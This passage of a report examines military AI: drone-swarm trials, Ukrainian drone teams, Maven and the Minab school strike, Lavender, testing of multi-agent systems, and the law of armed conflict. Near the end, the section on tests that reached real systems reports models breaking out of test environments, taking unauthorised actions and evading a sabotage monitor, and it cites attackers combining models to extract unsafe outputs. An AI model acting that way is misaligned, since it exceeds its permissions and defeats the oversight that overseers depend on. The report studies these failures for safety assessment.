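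The software has to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into tasks for a mixed fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the autonomous warfare group, said commanders should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

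Plain language is easy to use but often ambiguous. A commander who says "keep the road clear until noon" could want the drones to watch the road, block it or attack anything on it. An orchestrator that shows its plan before acting, as Scout AI's did, lets the commander catch a misreading. This helps less when the plan changes every few minutes, because the commander has to review each new version.

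The Pentagon's drone swarm contest had five stages and was due to last six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which names SpaceX and xAI among the participants. Companies that failed a stage were to be eliminated. Google's submission was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

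On November 19, ten months after the launch, the Department of War announced that the programme had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different vehicles. But the department will publish the results only when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders won't know how many vehicles one operator controlled or how often the software misunderstood an order. The department didn't explain in its announcement who would authorise a strike.

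In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for similar software, an orchestrator that works across vehicles from different makers. The sum matches the prize, but the company did not mention the contest, so the contract isn't evidence that it won. NODA AI promises that missions will continue in line with the commander's intent when communications degrade, which is also when the commander is least able to check whether the software has interpreted that intent correctly.

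### Swarm Forge

The Pentagon is also trying the opposite approach, decentralised control. For a project called Swarm Forge, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office asks for AI agents that assign roles among themselves, so that the loss of one machine doesn't stop the rest.

Its first public demonstration was much simpler. On January 8, 2026, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), a defense official said that a single operator had commanded the drones and called the event the first "kinetic" (armed) drone swarm on American soil. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.

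The software company Auterion gives a slightly different account. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that on January 13 one operator used the company's software to guide three armed drones to three separate targets. The two accounts agree on the number of drones if the leader was unarmed, but their dates differ, so either there were two tests or one date is wrong. A leader guiding three followers is a small hierarchy. In both accounts a person directed the attack, and neither shows that the drones chose their own targets or changed the plan among themselves.

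The project's later requirements are more ambitious. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes the solicitation for a June trial, which requires at least four drones flying at the same time, with control software from more than one company. The drones should complete whole missions autonomously, including finding and attacking a target. Operators should need to intervene as little as possible, while the drones remain under "meaningful human command". Those two aims can conflict. An operator who rarely intervenes may still be in command if the drones keep to the approved area and targets, but not if they can redefine the targets.

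The Pentagon also wants drones that can change their confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission. Suppose an operator approves attacks on anything the software classifies as a tank with at least 90 per cent confidence. If the threshold later drops to 60 per cent, the drones will miss fewer tanks but mistake more tractors for tanks and attack them, and the approval will cover strikes the operator never meant to allow. The solicitation does mention "dynamic operator control" of the recognition software, so a designer could require a person to approve each change.

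The office received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies, including Scout AI, for the trial, which it scheduled for June 22 to 26 at Camp Blanding. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, notes that some of the companies would only observe, so selection doesn't show that a company's drones worked. The Pentagon acknowledged in its solicitation that it still lacks the doctrine and stocks to use coordinated cheap drones in large numbers.

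### Trials at sea, in air defence and in Europe

Swarm Aero (2026) reports that, in a 2026 US Navy exercise at Key West, Florida, one operator used its Legion software to control seven different air and sea platforms through the entire kill chain, from finding targets to attacking them and assessing the damage. All three live shots hit, but this is little evidence of reliability, because a system that hits only 37 per cent of the time would still hit three out of three about one time in 20. The company also lists "peer-to-peer multi-user operations" among its achievements, which appears to mean people sharing control from ship and shore rather than machines negotiating. Swarm Aero calls the chain autonomous but does not say who approved each shot.

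US Africa Command is testing drones as a defence against other drones. In its CURTAIN CALL system, cameras and sensors alert a human operator, who can launch a "curtain" of drones to intercept the attack. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*, an official account of a trial in California in April and May 2026, reports that the system tracked threats and responded faster than in earlier tests, including when several drones attacked at once. Requiring the operator's approval before launch can work if the warning comes early enough, and a mistaken launch at a target in open sky usually endangers fewer people than a mistaken strike on the ground.

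A European trial gave a single drone more freedom. In September 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had selected a target and bombed it using a map that people had drawn, so people had shaped the attack before take-off. The test is relevant to whether software can choose what to hit, but not to how a team of agents divides work, because it involved only one drone.

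The Pentagon's large purchases of cheap attack drones have also begun with drones flown individually. In its Drone Dominance competition, the Pentagon uses test rankings to decide how many drones to order from each company. In the latest phase it ordered 14,000 from Neros Technologies, whose drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Swarm Defense, one of the competitors, says the third and fourth phases will require each operator to control more than one drone. The third phase is expected in spring 2027.

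In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the officials now in charge of these projects wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems they expand and which they cut. The policy is sensible as long as performance includes wrong targets and lost control as well as hits. If only hits count in a contest, a company has little reason to make its drones more cautious.

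### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. For example, a pilot might send one ahead to search for enemy aircraft with its radar while the pilot stays out of the enemy's range. Anduril and General Atomics each built a version for testing.

As of September 2025, Anduril planned to fly its YFQ-44A Fury jet semi-autonomously from the first flight. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that the company expected this to let it skip parts of the usual testing process. That may save time, but taking off and following a route autonomously doesn't show that an aircraft can choose a sensible action in combat.

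A year later the Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but the company was still working towards what Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, calls a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed teaming. Flying together requires the aircraft to keep a safe distance, while teaming would also require them to share tasks. For instance, the pilot could give the drone an area to search, and the drone would report what it finds. The flights therefore don't settle the main command question of who clears the drone to fire if the pilot is busy or out of contact.

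### Drone teams in Ukraine

Ukraine has used cooperating drones in combat, with software from a local company, Swarmer. Much of the public detail comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes passages in which a Ukrainian officer describes a typical attack on a Russian trench, using one reconnaissance drone and two that carry small bombs.

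The operator gives the drones a zone to search, and the command to engage once they have spotted an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the two bombers. The drones then decide among themselves which bomber will drop its bombs, and when. The operator can abort the mission. The crew also includes a planner and a navigator, so three people run three drones. That is far from the promise of one person directing a fleet, although the same crew could in principle handle more drones.

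Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, adds that the drones can adapt if one runs low on battery. The title suggests more autonomy than was described by the officer, who said a person chooses the zone and orders the attack. Swarmer also says humans approve strikes, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

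The group decides which bomber goes first, possibly without any negotiation. The bombers could exchange bids based on distance and battery charge, as in the auctions described earlier, or follow a fixed rule that the nearest one goes first. An observer on the ground could not tell the two methods apart, and the press accounts describe only the behaviour.

The swarms are also smaller than the word suggests. The officer typically flew three drones together and knew of units that had used eight. Swarmer had tested 25, but its filing for a share sale, as reported in razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*, describes systems that let one operator control dozens or hundreds of machines.

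SAN reports that early missions overloaded the drones' networks. If every drone has to communicate with every other, three drones need three connections, eight drones need 28, and 25 drones need 300. But links between drones also make it less likely that jamming the operator's signal will stop the attack.

Swarmer (2026) says its technology has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The officer's unit had used it just over 100 times by September 2025, and about a thousand units would have had to use it that often to reach the company's total. Use may have grown quickly since then. The company also doesn't say how many missions involved more than one drone, so many may have used the software for something simpler than coordination.

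The total also does not measure results. Swarmer has not said how many missions hit their target, how many drones were lost or whether an attack ever harmed civilians. Even if the Ukrainian army published those figures, it would be hard to tell how much the cooperation between drones helped, because commanders may use the software mainly for easier or harder missions. A fair comparison would need similar attacks with and without the software.

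### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is the best-known AI system in recent American warfare, and it works differently from a drone team. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to bring commercial technology into defence. Stratton and Kehrt write in The War Horse, a news site about the military, that thousands of Google employees objected in 2018 to their company's part in the project. Palantir now supplies the system.

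Maven is a decision-support system that covers much of the kill chain. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on a shared map, where image-recognition software marks objects that could be military targets. Analysts check the marks and can add objects to a list of proposed targets. The system helps staff match each proposed target with an available weapon, and an officer then decides whether to strike.

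Several programs may contribute to one recommendation without being agents that negotiate. For example, a program that marks a building and another that ranks it are stages in a process. Public accounts of Maven describe people and software working through shared lists of targets, with no bidding or bargaining between machines.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At that rate, one officer checking every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, but 20 officers dividing the targets among them could have spent almost half an hour on each.

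Even this calculation may be misleading, because a staff can prepare targets months before a war. That leaves more time to check each target, but the information can go out of date, so an old target needs a second check shortly before the strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the American strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

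These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose soldiers were using a building when it was added to a database, and it later became a school. If the software displayed the old entry, its maker could truthfully say that it had worked as designed, but the recommendation would still be wrong. If an analyst had reported the change and nobody updated the entry, an ignored warning would also be a cause. If the approving officer assumed that the system had checked the date, reliance on AI would have contributed too.

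Palantir's reply therefore concerns only the software, and leaves open whether the system presented old information as current or made a doubtful target look certain. The officials' account is also incomplete. Reporters relied on unnamed sources, who may want to protect their own service or blame a machine. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean anything from accepting one wrong label to skipping a required check.

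Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Its head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web, he also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A model could have summarised documents about the area, helped to rank targets or had nothing to do with the strike, and each case would call for a different remedy.

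The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. A useful account would give the age of the intelligence, the name or number of the programs that handled it, the warnings staff received, and how they responded. It would also show who approved the strike and what appeared on that person's screen. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the children died because of faulty software, faulty data, a human decision or some combination.

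### Human review in Gaza

Earlier reports about Israel's war in Gaza raised the same problem. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors if most of the wrongly identified people were men.

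The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that its systems were tools to help analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders haven't been able to inspect the records. Their testimony also contrasts with the experiment by Shandler and colleagues, in which Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from a machine. Both could be true if orders, workload and anger in wartime changed how people used their judgement. An experiment measures what people tend to do when free to choose, and an army can remove much of that freedom with a quota or a deadline.

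Like Maven, Lavender is evidence about how people review a machine's recommendations. It ranked people for human decision-makers and was not a team of agents dividing a task.

### How far the word "swarm" applies

DefenseScoop defines a drone swarm as a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate across a shared network to fulfil a specific military objective. This is broad enough to include four drones following a leader. The drones don't have to negotiate with each other or change the plan, so readers learn little from the word "swarm" about who decides what.

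| Case | Machines reported together | What divided the work | Negotiation among machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde, first test | Two bombs | The bombs, within preloaded rules | Yes, over which targets to attack |
| Scout AI | A ground vehicle and several drones | An orchestrator | None described |
| Swarm Forge, January 2026 | Four drones | A leader drone and one operator | None described |
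| Swarm Aero | Seven platforms | One operator, through Legion | None described |
| Ukraine | Usually three drones, up to eight | The drones, for the order and timing of bombing | Possible, method not described |

Of the systems used in combat, the Ukrainian ones best fit the word "team", because their members decide something that the operator has left open. They are an early case but perhaps not the first, since Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021. None of these cases provides public evidence that dozens of armed drones have negotiated a plan in battle.

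Trial organisers could make the claim that the drones negotiate easier to judge by switching off one drone at random partway through and publishing the messages the others exchanged. If the drones negotiate, the messages should show offers and a new division of work. If they follow a fixed plan, the missing drone's task will stay undone until the operator notices.

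## Whether testing can vouch for agent teams

A successful trial shows that a team of agents worked on one day, with one version of the software and one set of targets. A commander who wants to use the team next month needs a reason to expect the same result. Engineers set out that reason in an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two.

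Suppose testers claim that a group of drones will stay inside its approved area on at least 99 per cent of flights, and their evidence is 300 test flights in which no drone left it. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, they would see 300 clean flights only about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence is fairly strong. But they also need a reason to expect next month's flights to resemble the tests. If an enemy will jam the drones' navigation and nobody did so in the tests, another 300 flights of the same kind would add almost no support for the claim.

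Richard and colleagues think the weak part of an assurance case for agents is the argument linking the evidence to the claims. A developer can state clear claims and run many tests without showing that the agents will behave in operations as they did in the tests. Those tests could still fulfil a pledge of "rigorous testing" like the Pentagon's for Agent Network.

### What ordinary tests take for granted

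Richard and colleagues went through the 240 testing practices in their review and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions in four clusters:

| Cluster | What ordinary tests assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together their own sequences of steps |
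| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Agents can gain tools and teammates in service |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process | Small early differences grow over a long task |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes behaviour without a software update |
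| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | The behaviour of the parts predicts the behaviour of the whole | Agents act on each other's outputs |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can step in in time | Agents are fast, opaque and changeable |

Sampling can fail when the tester groups actions too broadly. Moving a maintenance unit between two rear areas and moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack starts are both unit reassignments. A tester who puts them in the same class and tries only the first will miss the dangerous one.

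A different problem is that memory can make an agent's behaviour drift away from what testers saw. For example, when the watch changes, the agent that maintains a naval task group's map passes on its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which are which. The software version stays the same, so no rule calls for a new test.

A change in an agent's priorities is hard to judge from outside. An agent that starts to prioritize a port over a bridge may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output would look the same in both cases.

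Richard and colleagues identify supervisability but don't assess it. The methods for studying it come from research on human operators, which their review didn't cover. Testers also can't tell whether an operator trusts a system too much until they have measured how well the system performs. The lack of an assessment is a large gap because, until testers have criteria for good supervision, a promise of human oversight means only that an operator will be present.

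Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and methods and ran no tests of their own. Their review can therefore show what published testing methods depend on, but not how often agents fail. However, the audit of the CAGE 4 contest did find that reproducible scores could support a wrong conclusion.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Engineers normally test a vehicle's radio and engine separately, then test the whole vehicle for problems in how the parts fit together. This works because the designers have fixed the connections in advance. Agents, however, often connect through text that one writes during the mission and another interprets.

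Plans that are sound separately can still conflict. Suppose a supply agent assumes that a brigade will stay south of a river until Thursday, while a strike agent assumes it will cross on Wednesday. Either plan could work alone, and the conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Staff officers might once have noticed it while talking to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

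Some failures belong to no single agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone and still form an unsafe pair. In the construction, each agent has a number, and the pair calls a dangerous program only if the numbers match. No amount of testing either agent alone would reveal this. The proof also gives a limit on how long a tester would have to watch a team to be sure it is safe:

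Nⁿ steps

Here n is the number of agents, and the proof's assumptions about each agent determine N. If N were 1,000, one agent would need up to 1,000 steps and four agents up to a trillion. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are.

Experiments suggest that models that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite one in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 49 hazardous tasks and found that models that were cautious alone were often less so in a team where one agent delegated to another, though two models did better in the team.

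*AgentS4D* (2026) compares 20 combinations of models and surrounding software and finds that safety depends on how the two work together. An armed force therefore can't certify a model once and assume the result holds in every headquarters that installs it, because the surrounding software may differ.

### A coalition and a rocket launcher

In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, several allied nations each run their own agents, under their own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chains of command. A coalition orchestrator combines the agents' outputs, which arrive as plain-language summaries. Each nation then acts through its own commanders.

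In a hypothetical case, a drone from Country C films a rocket launcher beside a bridge. Country A's rules allow an attack on any launcher in the area. Country B has the only aircraft in range, but its rules allow an attack only if the launcher is about to fire, which it isn't. C's agent reports that it has confirmed the launcher, A's agent reports that its rules permit an attack, and B's agent reports that an aircraft is ready. The orchestrator sends B's headquarters a recommendation stating that the launcher is confirmed, an attack is permitted and an aircraft is ready, even though B's own rules forbid the attack.

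Every part of that sentence repeats a true report, but the permission came from A and the aircraft belongs to B, whose rules forbid the strike. Tests of the separate parts would miss the mistake:

| What testers examine | What they check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C's agent | Whether it recognises a launcher | Pass |
| A's agent | Whether it applies A's rules correctly | Pass |
| B's agent | Whether it reports available aircraft correctly | Pass |
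| Orchestrator | Whether its summary matches the reports | Pass |
| Whole coalition | Whether B's aircraft attack only when B's rules allow it | Fail |

An officer in B's headquarters might catch the error, but could also read "permitted" and assume B's own lawyers had agreed. A stricter message format, in which every permission listed the nation that gave it and the forces it covered, would let software reject the mismatch.

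Even in a common format, the same word can mean different things. C may call a launcher "confirmed" after one camera has filmed it, while A requires two independent sensors. If C had already shared its video with A, A's agent might report the launcher too, and the orchestrator would count one camera as two sources. Richard and colleagues describe how an error can seem more credible with each agent that relays it.

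Suppose Country D joins a week later, with an agent that has passed D's own tests. The coalition's certified list of members is now out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that connecting the new agent also changes who exchanges information with whom, even though no national authority decided on that change.

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical as more nations join. If five nations' agents each have four possible settings, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a sixth nation raises the number to 4,096. Testers can cover every pair of settings for five nations in as few as 16 tests. But the launcher error needs three conditions at once: A's permissive rule, B's strict rule and B having the only aircraft in range, so those tests could miss it. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that failures in agent teams usually depend on only a few factors.

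Pairwise checks can also produce many false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines combinations of agent add-ons that are each safe alone, and estimates that only 18.2 per cent of the combinations a scanner flagged as risky were real risks. A coalition would need people to separate the real risks from the false alarms.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways teams of agents fail: spreading errors, garbled messages, weaknesses shared by similar models, conformity, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting goals. Its guidance covers teams in which one organisation controls every agent. In a coalition, one member may have no right to inspect the records of another member's agent, even when it needs them to trace a mistake.

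### How errors travel through a team

The best measurements come from civilian teams of language-model agents that answer questions or do office work. These measurements help explain how teams fail, but the failure rates would probably differ in a military headquarters.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of team. The teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received the error, but by 16 to 27 points when the error was in material all the agents shared. Extra agents may therefore protect a headquarters much better against one faulty agent than against a false entry in a shared database.

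Yu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that testers can still learn something about a team from measurements of its individual agents. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements along the team's message paths to rank situations by how strongly errors would spread. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with what happened, where 1 would be perfect. But they measured the agents while the team was working together, so a new member would probably require new measurements. The predictions were also better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size.

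Discussion between agents often fails to correct a mistake. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed team discussions. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9 per cent of them, and in 83.4 per cent they reached agreement in a faulty way, such as by settling on an answer too early. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the majority overrode it.

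Letting agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions, while increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. A staff that wants more reliable advice may do better to improve its agents' access to evidence than to add another agent.

How a team is organised also affects how much it amplifies errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the work. This supports central orchestration, as long as no enemy controls the orchestrator.

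In tests, teams of agents ranged from 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70 per cent worse on a planning game. Every team design tested did worse than a single agent in the game, where each step depended on earlier ones. Campaign planning also has many dependent steps, so armed forces shouldn't assume that a team will plan better than one agent.

Investigators may also have to look far back for the cause of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs, in which a typical error passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. Often an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

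As in CAGE 4, chance can make one team look better than another. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested two set-ups that were equivalent at the stage compared. One did 10 points better in the first batch of 100 tasks, but there was no difference in the second batch. Seven of ten recent team designs had reported gains too small to distinguish from the variation found in the paper.

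Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured this variation with one model on one set of customer-service tasks and found that it didn't transfer to other conditions. Richard and colleagues cite the result as a general problem for tests of whole teams, but it is narrower than that. The seven designs may work, but their developers need to repeat the tests.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of single models went wrong because the test environment wasn't what the testers thought it was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models entered the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. It also refers to OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

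Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed. In all four, testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company's checks before release hadn't revealed misconduct this serious. The company had never tested its models in an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no permitted solution.

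Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which a model took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's four incidents show how hard it is to make a test representative even for a single agent, which Anthropic calls an open research problem. Each incident involved one agent working alone, so they aren't evidence about teams.

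### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent team is safe". They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support once the methods mature:

| Cluster | Claims |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has a limited role in stated conditions. Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks right. Software checks dangerous actions against fixed rules before they happen. |
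| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can find its cause and judge whether it was justified. Authorised corrections reach every affected part of the system in time. |
| Composability | Tests of the whole team confirm or correct what tests of its members suggested. Testers can observe the messages between agents. They can trace failures and measure how errors spread. They can detect new abilities or goals that arise in the team. |

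For the coalition, a useful narrow claim would be that the system never passes a strike order to B's aircraft without B's permission. Software can enforce that rule, and testers can try to break it. The claim doesn't cover whether the target is a launcher, which needs separate evidence.

Testers can study how errors spread by inserting a known fault. They might change "one launcher" to "ten launchers" in a message, then note which agents repeat the error, which question it and whether it alters the final plan. They can also record everything an agent receives, then replay the run with one item changed.

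The idea of a limited role comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Wartime conditions are harder to specify in advance because the enemy looks for ones the specification leaves out.

Testers can use another language model to judge long records of agents' work, but that model needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to explore results and sort cases, and caution that many of the other methods are also unproven in command and control.

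### Evidence that expires

Some evidence can be gathered only in service, after agents have built up memories and met real opponents. Richard and colleagues therefore want the decision to field a system to be ongoing. Evidence would expire under conditions set in advance, and a named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A new team member, a new model or a measured change in behaviour could require new tests. Legal weapons reviews face a similar difficulty when a system changes after approval.

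One way to look for change is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system. Every week, operators could give the copy and the version in service the same sample of live information and compare their recommendations. Differences may come from what the version in service has stored since certification, though some could be chance.

Nuclear plants undergo regular safety reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get approval in advance for a range of later changes. An army could similarly approve routine map updates in advance but require new team tests whenever another nation's agent joins.

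The hardest part is deciding how much change is too much, which Richard and colleagues leave open. They warn that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can end up classing a slow decline as normal. Monitors can be misled in other ways too. Anthropic found that a monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed the most serious of the company's four incidents, because it took the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated as true.

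### The case for fielding teams anyway

Military need is a serious counter-argument. The authority that decides whether to field a system weighs test results against operational need, cost and schedule. A force losing drones to jamming every day may reasonably accept a poorly tested agent team if its current equipment is worse. People can also die while it waits for better evidence.

Human staffs make mistakes too, which is a further reason not to demand perfection of agent teams. Officers misread reports, forget things and hand over to replacements who know less. Allied staffs could have made the mistake about the launcher without any software, and people in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment often produced plans that wouldn't have worked.

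Errors are also common in teams that succeed. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of 500 successful discussions. Successful and failed teams made reasoning errors about equally often, but failures to recover appeared in 37 per cent of successful discussions and 94 per cent of unsuccessful ones. It would be fair to judge both agents and people by how often they catch a mistake before it does harm.

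These arguments justify comparing agent teams with human staffs on the same tasks, and fielding the teams where they do better. But a comparison in a single headquarters would not reveal the risk that agents built on the same model make the same mistake everywhere at once.

A force that can't wait for better evidence can still limit the risk. The coalition, for example, could start by using its orchestrator as an adviser and have each nation's lawyers check every recommendation that involves that nation's forces. Their corrections would show how often the orchestrator applied one country's permission to another country's aircraft.

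## What law and policy require

An armed force that can't wait for better evidence about its agents must still obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its treaties and customary rules bind all sides in a war, including when they use AI agents. Governments also set their own rules, such as defence ministry directives, which they can change on their own, and sign declarations that no court can enforce. Most government documents specifically about military AI are directives or declarations.

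### Three duties in every attack

Distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and times that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

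The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. The United States and Israel haven't joined it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law. The duties already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, although no treaty deals with those weapons specifically.

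The Protocol places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. All three duties become harder for them to fulfil when several AI agents contribute to one attack.

Under the Protocol's rules on distinction, attackers who aren't sure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Agents that summarise each other's reports can leave out doubts, for example by changing "probable missile launcher" to "missile launcher". The officer who receives the final report then has no reason to apply the rule.

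Strikes that are proportionate individually can be disproportionate together. Suppose a hospital has two power lines. One agent recommends cutting the northern line, which also feeds an enemy radar, and another recommends cutting the southern line, which also feeds a command post. Each notes that the hospital can use the other line. Either recommendation may be lawful alone, but carrying out both would black out the hospital. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that it judges military advantage by the attack as a whole. A team of agents that estimates civilian harm one strike at a time can't support that judgement.

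People need a way to cancel an attack after it has begun. If a drone films a bus entering the target area, its report must reach the agent controlling the weapon in time to prevent impact. In a peer-to-peer team, the drone may not know which agent that is. A designer could let every agent halt any attack, but then a single captured agent could halt every attack.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including errors that arise from interactions between AI agents. Convicting an individual is harder, because most war crimes require proof of what that person knew or intended.

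### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about whether an agent that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. On a narrow reading, a state reviews only the missile, while on a broad one it also reviews the software that proposed the target, because that software helps determine whom the missile kills. The broad reading better fits the purpose of a review, but the treaty has no body that could impose it.

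Reviewers also have to decide how much of a team to examine at once. Separate reviews of the two agents in the hospital example would find nothing wrong with either.

The Pentagon is shortening some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of September 28, 2026 on defences against drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Limited review is reasonable for a simple microphone, but it is riskier if the sensor's software labels an aircraft hostile and another agent launches an interceptor based on that label.

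### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, so the latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

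The directive's central requirement is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". A commander could meet the standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launching a weapon that finds its own targets. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

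Instead, it imposes a procedure:

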